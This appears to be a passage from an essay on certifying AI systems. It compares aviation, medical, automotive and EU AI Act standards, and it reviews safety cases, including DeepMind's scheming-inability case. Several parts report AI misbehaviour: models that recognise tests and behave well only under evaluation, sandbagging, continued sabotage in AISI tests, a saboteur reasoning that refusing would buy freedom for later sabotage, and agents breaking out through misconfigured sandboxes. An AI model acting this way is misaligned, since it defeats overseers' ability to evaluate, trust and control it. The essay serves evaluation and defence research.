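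Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how much a model helps with a dangerous task by having some people attempt a safe stand-in for the task with the model and others without it. Similar performance in the two groups doesn't alone show that the model is harmless, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. They recommend deciding beforehand how large an effect would be worrying, and claiming safety only if the data rule out an effect of that size. An evaluator who searches for harm could apply the same rule by stating in advance which flaws the search should be able to find and how often it should find them.

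### Models that recognise a test

A positive control gives the right value of q₁ only if the system under examination is as easy to catch as the control. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them is much harder to catch. Suppose 20% of unsafe systems always behave well when tested, and campaigns never raise false alarms. Every safe system then passes every campaign, and so does a fifth of the unsafe ones. If the odds start even, no number of clean campaigns can lower the probability that the system is unsafe below 0.2/(1 + 0.2), or about 17%. If each campaign catches 90% of the other unsafe systems, the first lowers the probability to 22% and the second to just over 17%, so the hospital would gain almost nothing by paying for a third.

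More varied tests wouldn't help either if the model responds to all of them with the same decision to behave. Kaur points out that every result then depends on that one decision, so no combination of tests can provide more information than the decision does.

If campaigns sometimes raise false alarms, a long clean record can be evidence that a system is unsafe. Suppose each campaign wrongly flags 10% of safe systems but never flags unsafe systems that recognise tests. Then 12% of safe systems would get through 20 campaigns without an alarm, compared with 20% of unsafe ones. A clean record would therefore raise the probability that a system is unsafe from 50% to about 62%.

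The 20% figure is invented. To measure the real share, researchers would need a representative collection of unsafe models, including some that hide their unsafe behaviour in tests. Treutlein and colleagues leave saboteurs that can recognise tests for future work. Counting how often models remark that they are in a test doesn't measure the share, because a model can notice a test and misbehave anyway, or notice it without saying so.

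Models can pick up clues that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI described an agent it had placed in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs made use of its suspicion that it was being tested. When told to release another model without authorisation, it considered that the order might be a test and that refusing would win it more freedom for real sabotage later, and it refused. The auditor could read this reasoning, but one who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

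Current models don't consistently hide misbehaviour in tests. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. In another set of its tests, models had the chance to continue an act of sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution about these results because models increasingly recognise evaluations and because the tests cover few kinds of misbehaviour. Even so, the nonzero rates suggest that those three models don't always behave well under test. The zero for Opus 4.7 could mean that it is less inclined to sabotage or that it is better at recognising the test, and more runs of the same test wouldn't settle which.

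One remedy is to test the agent on real work, as in the hospital's trial with clerks approving drafts. The requests themselves would then be no different from those in normal use. But an agent that knows about the clerks could still wait to misbehave until they stop checking.

### What inspecting the model's internals adds

Researchers can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on a model's answers. If inspecting internal activity exposed half of the systems that hide unsafe behaviour in tests and never raised a false alarm, the lowest probability that a system is unsafe after clean results would fall from 17% to about 9%. If the inspection also wrongly flagged 30% of safe systems, that minimum would be about 12.5%.

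Tools that examine a model's internals have had mixed results so far. Taylor and colleagues' auditors looked for deception using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tasks, and were more effective than reading its answers. But they also flagged double negatives from harmless models, and the auditors had trouble deciding how far to trust them. In Anthropic's hidden-goal game, by contrast, tools for interpreting the model's internals and a tool for searching its training data were key to success.

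In *AuditBench*, such tools helped only with the easier models. For models that had learned their flaws from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points, partly because agents wasted effort on false leads. The best prompting tools did better than any of the internal tools. In one case, an agent using ordinary chat discovered a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It discovered the bias in 8 runs with one internal tool, 14 with another, and 15 with each of two prompting tools.

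This comparison may understate the value of inspection for finding flaws that testing misses, which is the purpose that matters most here. The *AuditBench* models refused to confess their flaws but still displayed them in suitable conversations, so a good enough set of prompts could bring them out. Prompts would find nothing in a model that always behaves well under test. However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of the kind they used may leave unusually clear traces inside a model, so flaws that arise naturally could be harder to see.

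A certifier can get round this problem for hidden abilities by training the model before testing it. When Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a test question, all of them returned to full performance. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it didn't reliably identify the sandbaggers, but a certifier who only wants to measure what a model can do doesn't need to identify them. The method requires someone to have thought of the ability and to have a correct answer to train on. It also doesn't work for testing a model's intentions, because a model trained on an example of sabotage might commit sabotage afterwards even if it would never have done so before.

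## Bounded standards in aviation, medicine, road vehicles and AI law

Regulators approve aircraft, drugs and cars without a complete list of the harms these might cause. A regulator that certifies an airliner judges that this type of aircraft meets a stated level of risk if people fly and maintain it as its manuals require. The regulator doesn't promise that nobody will ever die in one. The operating domain is the set of conditions and uses that such a judgement covers, and the residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards. Manheim's metal rod has a certificate of this kind, though nobody has listed every way it might hurt someone.

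If a safety certificate makes only a bounded claim, then requiring a complete list of an AI system's unsafe behaviours before certifying it sets a standard that no certified product has ever met. But a bounded certificate still needs evidence, and the kind of evidence that supports an airliner's certificate may not exist for a language model.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the rules on how manufacturers assess the systems of large passenger aircraft. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sorts failures by their effects, and the worse the effects, the less often it allows a failure to happen.

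| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours (no calculation needed) |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

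The last figure goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In the 1960s the British authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. It therefore wanted such faults to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard to check this was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion flight hours.

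Nobody had listed the conditions, so the figure of 100 was a guess. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions and each just met its target, together they would cause ten times as many accidents as the authority intended.

Besides the numerical limit, the FAA requires manufacturers to assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. This protects passengers from causes of failure that nobody has thought of, because an aircraft that can fly on one engine can do so whatever stopped the other. The FAA also expects manufacturers to leave margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". If experience suggests that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated rate below one in a billion isn't enough. The FAA couldn't define suitable accident scenarios for emergency slides and lighting, so it exempts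 them from the calculation and requires particular design features instead.

Manufacturers still have to write a list, but it starts with the functions an aircraft can lose, such as thrust or steering. That list is much shorter than a list of causes and changes little between designs. A general-purpose language model has no comparable list, because its users decide what it is for.

### Why software has no target failure rate

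Engineers can estimate how often a pump will break from how often similar pumps have broken. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails when it meets a situation that somebody got wrong during development, and it fails again each time that situation returns. The FAA's earlier guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), called it "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that remain after development and testing. Testing alone also can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion, because by Butler and Finelli's calculation the test would take a million years.

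The FAA therefore accepts evidence about how developers wrote and checked the software. The usual guideline is DO-178. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains that the version then in force had 66 objectives, including ones for reviews, tests and tracing each requirement to the code. Software whose failure could be catastrophic had to meet all 66, and software that could cause only minor failures had to meet 28.

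It isn't obvious why more evidence that software is correct should mean that it fails less often. Rushby's answer uses the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it would never cause a safety failure however long people used it. Perfect software never fails, so

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect and test it to show that it fails less than, say, once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely on the development process to make imperfection improbable. Rushby doubted that this process achieves the official rate of one failure in a billion hours. Software had contributed to several incidents, so he thought the true rate might be one in 10 million hours or worse. If testing of the whole aircraft implicitly contributes a factor of 1,000, the process may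 leave a chance of about one in 10,000 that the software is imperfect. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that the process cannot achieve the official rate.

Rushby also reports that essentially all flight software failures came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. The process is good at making software meet its written requirements. It is weakest when those requirements are wrong, and proofs have the same weakness.

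DO-178 can't provide even this much for a trained neural network. Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that such methods depend on people inspecting and interpreting the code, whereas a network's behaviour is spread across parameters that nobody can read that way. An inspector can confirm that a developer followed a careful training process, but can't trace a rule such as "never disclose a diagnosis" to the part of the model that implements it.

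### Downer's explanation and the 737 MAX

Airliners are nevertheless extremely safe. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) argues that neither the tests nor the calculations can explain why. For example, if each of two engines has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million, but only if the failures are independent. Birds fly in flocks, so an aircraft that hits one bird may well lose both engines. To be accurate to one part in a billion, an analyst would have to anticipate every such connection.

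Downer argues that regulators really predict the safety of a new aircraft from the service record of its predecessors. This works because manufacturers have refined the same basic design for almost seventy years. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used both for decades. They also learn from each accident. After two De Havilland Comets crashed in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress was cracking the fuselage at the corners of the rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had oval windows ever since.

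Concorde, the aircraft for which regulators devised their target, departed from that design and was the one whose safety they were least able to predict. It also had a worse record, with one crash, in 2000, in about 50,000 flights. One crash is very little evidence, so the 95% range for its crash rate is wide, from about one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. Downer cites a calculation that someone taking a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to have an even chance of dying in a crash, or about one death in 10 million flights. Even the lowest rate in Concorde's range is five times that.

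The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder test because it looked like a small change to an old design. The University of Michigan's *Boeing 737 Max* says that regulators were less strict about existing technology and assumed the new 737s were largely the same as approved models. But the MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which sometimes made the nose pitch up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected MCAS had acted on false readings from a single sensor. The FAA (2022) later listed safety issues including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, the repeated commands it could give and the amount of control it had over the aircraft.

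An unlisted hazard doesn't explain the 737 Max crashes well. Guidance from 1988 already told manufacturers to assume that any single part could fail. An international panel of regulators found that MCAS had not been properly evaluated during certification, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. DW reports that the panel also faulted the FAA for using outdated procedures, failing to apply its own rules and having too few experts to oversee the changes.

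The crashes fit Downer's explanation, but a stable design is good evidence only if it really is stable, and a manufacturer that gets faster approval for a "small change" has a reason to describe a large one that way. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* calls the defects avoidable and links them to a change in Boeing's culture. Anyone could have identified Concorde's wings and the MAX's new software as departures from stable design before the crashes. This counters the objection that the theory can explain any result by crediting safe aircraft to stability and blaming unsafe ones on departures from it.

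If Downer is right, the aviation record is poor evidence that regulators can certify a new kind of technology. He draws that conclusion about nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied to build up a comparable record.

### What drug trials miss

Drugs are a better comparison for a new AI system, because regulators approve new drugs without decades of use. ICH E1, an international guideline from the 1990s, calls for testing a drug on about 1,500 people, including at least 100 for a year, if it is meant for long-term treatment of a condition that isn't life-threatening. If none of those 100 suffers a particular serious harm, there is reasonable assurance, according to the guideline, that the harm affects no more than 3% of patients in a year. The 3% figure follows from the rule of three. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is an 86% chance that none of the 1,500 will die of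 it.

Regulators keep monitoring drugs after approving them because safety problems can emerge later. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. After approval, 71 of them (32%) had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a new warning of the most prominent kind or a public safety announcement. The first problem typically emerged about four years after approval. Manufacturers withdrew only three of the drugs, and doctors could keep prescribing the other 68 with better information about the risks.

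Surveillance can be slow when a drug causes a common illness, because a doctor whose patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Merck withdrew its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in 2004, five years after approval. The evidence that led to the withdrawal came from a trial comparing the drug with a placebo. Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

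Unlike red-teaming and transcript reviews, such trials can detect harm without researchers having to recognise it in any individual case or know how the drug causes it. Researchers choose a broad outcome, such as death or admission to hospital, and count how often it happens in each group. A developer could similarly give a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of a large group of volunteers and compare the two halves' health and friendships a year later. If growing dependence on the chatbot made users lonelier, the comparison might show it even if no single answer looked wrong. But the developer may have replaced the model before the year is over.

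### Unknown hazards on the road

ISO 21448, a road vehicle safety standard published in 2022, addresses hazards that engineers can't fully list in advance. It covers harm from systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough. For instance, a car's camera may work perfectly while the software fails to recognise a man carrying a mattress as a pedestrian. The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers improve the car's handling of known hazardous scenarios or restrict where it may drive. They look for unknown ones through simulation and road tests, and must argue that those still undiscovered pose an acceptably low risk. One way to support this argument is to drive a distance fixed in advance without meeting a new hazard.

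ISO 21448 therefore requires a limit on how often unlisted hazards occur, which holds only within the operating domain. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why a domain's definition should include how common things are as well as which things it covers. The example is a program that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with the opposite mixture measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. If the developer had promised 90%, the first tester would pass the program and the second would fail it, even though both calculated its accuracy correctly.

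UN rules also limit what a manufacturer has to prevent. Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at up to 130 kilometres an hour, without constant attention from the driver. These systems must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, with preventability judged against a competent and careful human driver. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving more generally. It relies on an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, physical tests and monitoring on the road.

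Human drivers also provide an existing level of risk to compare with, which most AI systems lack. Kusano and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, analysed 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. They estimated that crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent than with human drivers on similar roads. Waymo has an interest in this result, but the difference is large.

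The same data can't show much about deaths. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash over that distance. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below that average. If its software changed in ways that matter during those miles, the developer would have to argue that each new version was at least as safe as the last.

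### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act uses the same legal techniques. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including many in employment, law enforcement and medical devices. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of intended use and to consider foreseeable misuse. They must reduce these risks until they can judge the residual risk acceptable, and add any risks that later monitoring reveals to their assessment. They must also test each system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand and suited to its intended purpose.

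The Act therefore requires providers to list only the risks that a careful provider could have foreseen. This is a sensible way to decide who is at fault, but it doesn't show how likely the public is to be harmed, since an unforeseeable harm hurts people just as much. People can also disagree in hindsight about what was foreseeable. Hardly anyone would have predicted that a model would send the police a false tip about a murder, but a careful developer might well have predicted that a model with internet access would submit forms it shouldn't.

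Levy and Perl complain that neither the Act nor any other major framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Under Article 9, the provider sets its own thresholds. For most high-risk uses the provider also does the assessment, so the result is a supplier's declaration, not a certificate from an independent body.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have different duties. A model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and reduce any risks found. The Act sets no safety threshold for the model to meet and provides no certificate of safety. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December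 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery.

The United States had no binding federal AI law as of early 2026, according to Levy and Perl. A law that required approval before release, as for drugs, would have to specify what approval means. A regulator could certify the bounded claim that a model had passed particular tests for dangers such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators already run such tests. Certifying that the model's overall risk is acceptable would require an agreed level of risk and a way to measure it across every use, and neither exists.

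### Levy and Perl's statistical certificate

Levy and Perl propose a way to supply the missing numbers for narrower systems. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of inputs the certificate covers, ε. A tester would then sample from that range and calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate. The system passes if that limit is no higher than δ. The tester needs no access to the system's internals and can repeat the test after every significant update.

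How many deaths are tolerable is a political question. This order prevents a developer from answering it privately, by choosing when to stop testing, and so hiding the choice from the people at risk. Once the authority has published δ, anyone who disagrees can object, and another laboratory can repeat the test and dispute the certificate if it gets a different result.

The statistics are less convincing. The method takes an image that a network classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records how confident the network is in the most plausible wrong answer for each. It fits a normal distribution to these scores and uses the curve to estimate how often the wrong answer would win. In Levy and Perl's example, a camera system for emergency braking must fail less than once in a billion hours. On a normal curve, a one-in-a-billion score lies about six standard deviations from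 the average, far beyond the scores in an ordinary sample, so checking that the scores look normal mostly tests the middle of the curve.

Levy and Perl say that developers can use a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to calculate how many samples they need. For a margin of error of one in a billion and 99% confidence, the answer is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take roughly 73,000 years at a million tests a second. Levy and Perl report that on inputs with typing errors, the method's estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. That margin is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

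The procedure also starts only from images that the network gets right, so if the network misses the man with the mattress in the original picture, the calculation leaves that failure out. Levy and Perl present the braking system as an illustration and didn't test a real one. Their approach could work with a less ambitious δ and a sample that includes the network's ordinary mistakes, but it would then be close to the random sampling that certifiers can already do.

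### Where a general-purpose model differs

Bounded standards show that a certificate can be issued and be meaningful without a complete list of unsafe behaviours. Whether such a certificate would justify confidence in a general-purpose model depends on whether the conditions that made the older certificates trustworthy also hold for that model.

Such a model has no narrow operating domain. Wiesbrock could correct the testers' results because he knew the proportions of cats and dogs, but nobody knows what proportions of next year's conversations will involve legal advice, computer code or confessions of suicidal thoughts. Trivial changes in wording or format can also matter. Levy and Perl cite research by Stanovsky and colleagues in which leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests 5–20% of the time after such changes.

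Models also change faster than their service records can accumulate. According to Rushby, new generations of aircraft arrive every 10 or 20 years, while an AI company may replace its main model several times a year. Some lessons carry over. Anthropic had already described, in earlier models, the faults it blamed for its July incidents, so a certifier who had studied those models would have known what to look for. But a persistent tendency doesn't give a new model a service record, and nobody has shown how many fault-free hours with one model should count in favour of the next.

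Another difference is that attackers can quickly change how often an AI system fails. The FAA leaves sabotage out of the external events its safety assessments cover, and Levy and Perl exclude attacks from their certificate. Birds don't adapt to engines, so a rate of engine failure from bird strikes measured last year still applies, whereas a newly published jailbreak can make an AI system's measured failure rate useless. Aviation deals with hijackers through separate measures such as locked cockpit doors, and an AI certificate could leave misuse to a separate security assessment. The public would then need both the certificate and the security assessment, and security assessments go out of date much sooner.

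Independent backups are also harder to build for AI. Aircraft designers gain much of their reliability from backups, but a second copy of a model is a weak check on the first. An input that causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the other, just as one flock of birds can disable both engines. A different kind of checker, such as a payment gateway with a fixed limit, makes a better backup.

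The most serious difference is that an AI accident could be too large to learn from. Aviation became safer by learning from crashes that killed many people but were each small enough for the industry to survive, and medicine likewise learned about rofecoxib's dangers after patients had been harmed. An AI system that could cause a catastrophe has to meet its bounded standard before any accident, when the evidence is weakest.

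### Approving a use instead of a model

A language model has no narrow domain, but a certifier can create one by certifying the complete system that contains the model. Rushby notes that the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, never software on its own, because experience shows that many hazards come from unexpected interactions between systems. An AI certifier could likewise refuse to certify a language model but certify a hospital appointment system that contains it.

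Suppose that system uses one fixed version of a model, reads only the appointment calendar and sends at most 200 letters a day from an approved set of templates. A clerk checks a sample every Friday. The certifier can't list every mistake the model might make, but the limits apply to all of them. If the model starts directing patients to the wrong clinic on Monday morning, it can send at most 1,000 letters by Friday evening, and none can contain a diagnosis because the model never sees one. The hospital can test the system on last year's appointments, in the right proportions, and test it again before installing a new version.

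These limits have to be built into the system, because instructions alone don't keep people inside an operating domain. Doctors may legally prescribe a drug for conditions its approval doesn't cover, and Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that American doctors did so in about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs. An instruction in a certificate not to ask the appointment system for medical advice probably wouldn't stop staff from asking either, but a system that can only fill in templates can't give medical advice.

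Approving each use separately can miss the risk of many systems failing together. If 10,000 organisations build approved systems on the same model, those systems share its flaws. Each certifier may correctly judge that a failure in one system would be small and local, but a fault that appears on a particular date, or an attack that works on every copy, could affect all 10,000 at once. No single certificate covers this combined risk, so somebody has to assess it separately. One remedy is to require some critical services, such as neighbouring hospitals, to use models from different developers, though models trained on similar data may still fail together.

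Many people also want an assistant that can handle many kinds of task, and a developer can't offer that while confining it to appointment letters. The developer can still require approval for some actions, such as spending money or running code on other people's computers, while letting the assistant answer questions freely. This limits the harm from its actions more than the harm from its advice. Anyone who downloads a model's published parameters can remove such restrictions.

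Approval before release would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Drug trials pose the same problem, so in the United States a company must submit its plan to the FDA before it first gives a new drug to people, and the agency can stop the trial before it starts. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to dangerous tests and ask a developer to show that its barriers hold before it puts a capable agent behind them.

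## Safety cases and their independent review

To approve the hospital's appointment system, a certifier has to combine a proof about the software that controls access to records, a test on last year's appointments and the judgement of the people who looked for hazards. In a safety case, the developer explains how such evidence fits together to show that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins), new British systems for defence, nuclear power and rail need one before certification. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety cases could also help companies and governments regulate the most advanced AI models.

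### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this system is acceptably safe for sending appointment letters at this hospital until next December". The developer divides this claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and supports each with evidence. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument. The developer can answer it with more evidence, narrow the claim so the doubt no longer applies, or openly accept the doubt as part of the residual risk.

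| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The system can't read diagnoses | A proof about the access software | The calendar includes clinic names, and "oncology" gives a diagnosis away |
| At most one letter in 3,000 names the wrong clinic | 10,000 of last year's appointments, with no errors | A new clinic has opened since then |
| A clerk will notice a fault at the next weekly check | A trial with planted errors | Clerks who never find anything may stop reading carefully |
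| The hospital has considered every significant hazard | Hazard reviews by two teams | Both teams may have missed one |

The hospital can act on most of these doubts. For example, it can remove clinic names from the calendar and add the new clinic to the test. But someone who doubts the hazard list can often say only that something may be missing. In a safety case, the argument from the missing list is a doubt of this kind. It affects the sub-claim about the hazard list but not the proof or the test results, so a certifier can ask how large the doubt is.

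Suppose a reviewer estimates each sub-claim's chance of being false as 0.1% for the proof, 1% for the test, 4% for the clerks and 15% for the hazard list. If the top claim follows from the four sub-claims, it can be false only if at least one of them is. The chance of that is at most the sum, 20.1%, even if the doubts are related, so the reviewer can be at least 79.9% confident in the top claim. Halving the doubt about the hazard list would raise this minimum to about 87%, while halving the other three doubts would raise it to only about 82%.

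A third team or a systematic method such as STPA might reduce that doubt. The hospital can also replace the sub-claim with one that is easier to defend, such as that no mistake, foreseen or not, will affect more than 1,000 letters between Friday checks.

### DeepMind's case about scheming

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, couldn't cause severe harm this way inside the company:

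1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs two abilities. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it can work out and use facts about its own deployment.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So it couldn't cause severe harm, even if its goals were bad.

This is a clever way to do without a list of harms. If the first premise is true, nobody has to predict what a scheming model would do, because any scheming would require both abilities. DeepMind also did not have to show that the model had good goals, which is much harder.

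But the first premise still depends on a short list of threats. DeepMind had considered three, in which a model sabotages code, research or people's decisions. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) restates the premise as applying to "the three threats we expect to be important". A model might need much less stealth to do harm in a way that is not on the list.

DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model is a customer-support agent that can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, and has to work out when an occasional check would catch it. In one situational awareness test, a setting limits how much text the model can write at a time, so it can finish its task only by noticing the limit and changing the setting. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, gives scores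 of two out of five for stealth and two out of eleven for situational awareness.

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, passed one of four stealth tests and three of eleven tests of situational awareness. Outside evaluators also found that it had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. Google used this argument to dismiss a worrying result, even though it describes this way of assessing misalignment as exploratory.

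### What six outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports an independent review of the 2025 case. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for stating its argument more explicitly than most developers do. They held it to the standard they would apply if it were used to decide whether to deploy a dangerous system, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it only as research.

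DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it had described such harm as serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a threshold to judge the argument, so they chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers also couldn't tell which system DeepMind was calling safe. A model in use comes with instructions, memory, tools, monitors and people who approve its actions. The reviewers described eleven such components and pointed out that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. The other components can supply what the model lacks. For instance, a model that would never have worked out where it was running may read this in its instructions. The term "internal deployment" was also unclear, since it might mean use within DeepMind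 alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and software on billions of devices.

DeepMind had not argued that its three threats were the only important ones. The reviewers, a small outside team working part-time, looked for others and found several that required neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox that has open internet access and privileged credentials by mistake, and the agent uses them to establish itself outside the company. The reviewers published this in April 2026. Three months later, Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by its own models, which a similar misconfiguration had made possible.

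The test results were weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on one task, in which the model must realise that it has to edit a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. In a third stealth test, models steered people towards bad decisions without being detected 35–56% of the time, which counts slightly against the claim.

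The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably do these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. For example, a model that understands its situation well might still fail to edit a file because it is bad at using tools.

DeepMind also hadn't shown that the model performed as well as it could on the tests. A model that recognises a test of situational awareness already has some situational awareness, and a scheming model would have a reason to fail the test.

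Google looked for signs that Gemini 3 Pro was underperforming on purpose by running automated checks and having people read transcripts of its reasoning. Google found several cases in which the model recognised that its environment was artificial, but none in which it deliberately underperformed. In one stealth test, the model considered "sandbagging" by giving up its secret goal and finishing only its ordinary tasks, but decided to keep pursuing the goal. These checks are useful evidence as long as a model's written reasoning reflects how it makes decisions.

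Some of the reviewers' other objections are less damaging. For example, they wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities, when it had claimed only that the model lacked one or the other. If severe harm requires both, the absence of either is enough to rule it out. Showing that both are missing would guard against an error in one set of tests, but DeepMind's argument is valid without it.

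### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind argued, by comparison with employees, that a scheming model would need as much stealth as the most skilled humans. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so it should also stop a model that is less skilled at hiding. In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind stated the premise about employees as the claim that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm".

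The reviewers responded by citing two accidents. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, a single change passed the ordinary checks and reached a system where it could do enormous damage, even though nobody was hiding anything.

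Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it wasn't severe harm by their definition. CrowdStrike's faulty update clearly did cause severe harm, and that one case is enough to refute a claim that such harm can't happen.

Both accidents are relevant to DeepMind's safety case, even though it focuses on scheming. The reviewers understood from DeepMind that it had deliberately made its top claim broader, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. The accidents also matter for the narrower claim about scheming. If code reviewers can miss an honest mistake, they can miss a deliberate change that looks like one, so a saboteur wouldn't need exceptional stealth. It would still need to know which change would do great damage, and most faulty changes do little. The accidents therefore show that DeepMind overestimated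 how much stealth a saboteur would need, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused such damage on purpose.

DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review, addresses some of the same weaknesses. Google now watches for a lower level of stealth, the ability to get round "basic oversight mechanisms". Once a model has this ability, and enough situational awareness that Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control, the company will regularly assess the remaining risk. Google may consider the model's tendencies and the defences around it as well as its abilities, and will include risky uses inside the company in its assessments.

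A model below all of Google's thresholds counts as acceptable because it shouldn't have the abilities needed for serious harm. Google requires a full safety case only at its "critical" levels, and the threshold for stealth and situational awareness is a lesser, "tracked" one. A model could therefore cross the threshold that the 2025 safety case was about without Google having to write another.

DeepMind had limited the 2025 case to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors over the following four months, so it was not meant to cover the models of late 2026. By October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) listed "AI control" among the company's safeguards. AI control means monitoring and restricting a model in case it is scheming, so that safety doesn't depend on the model being unable to scheme.

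### Anthropic's sabotage risk report

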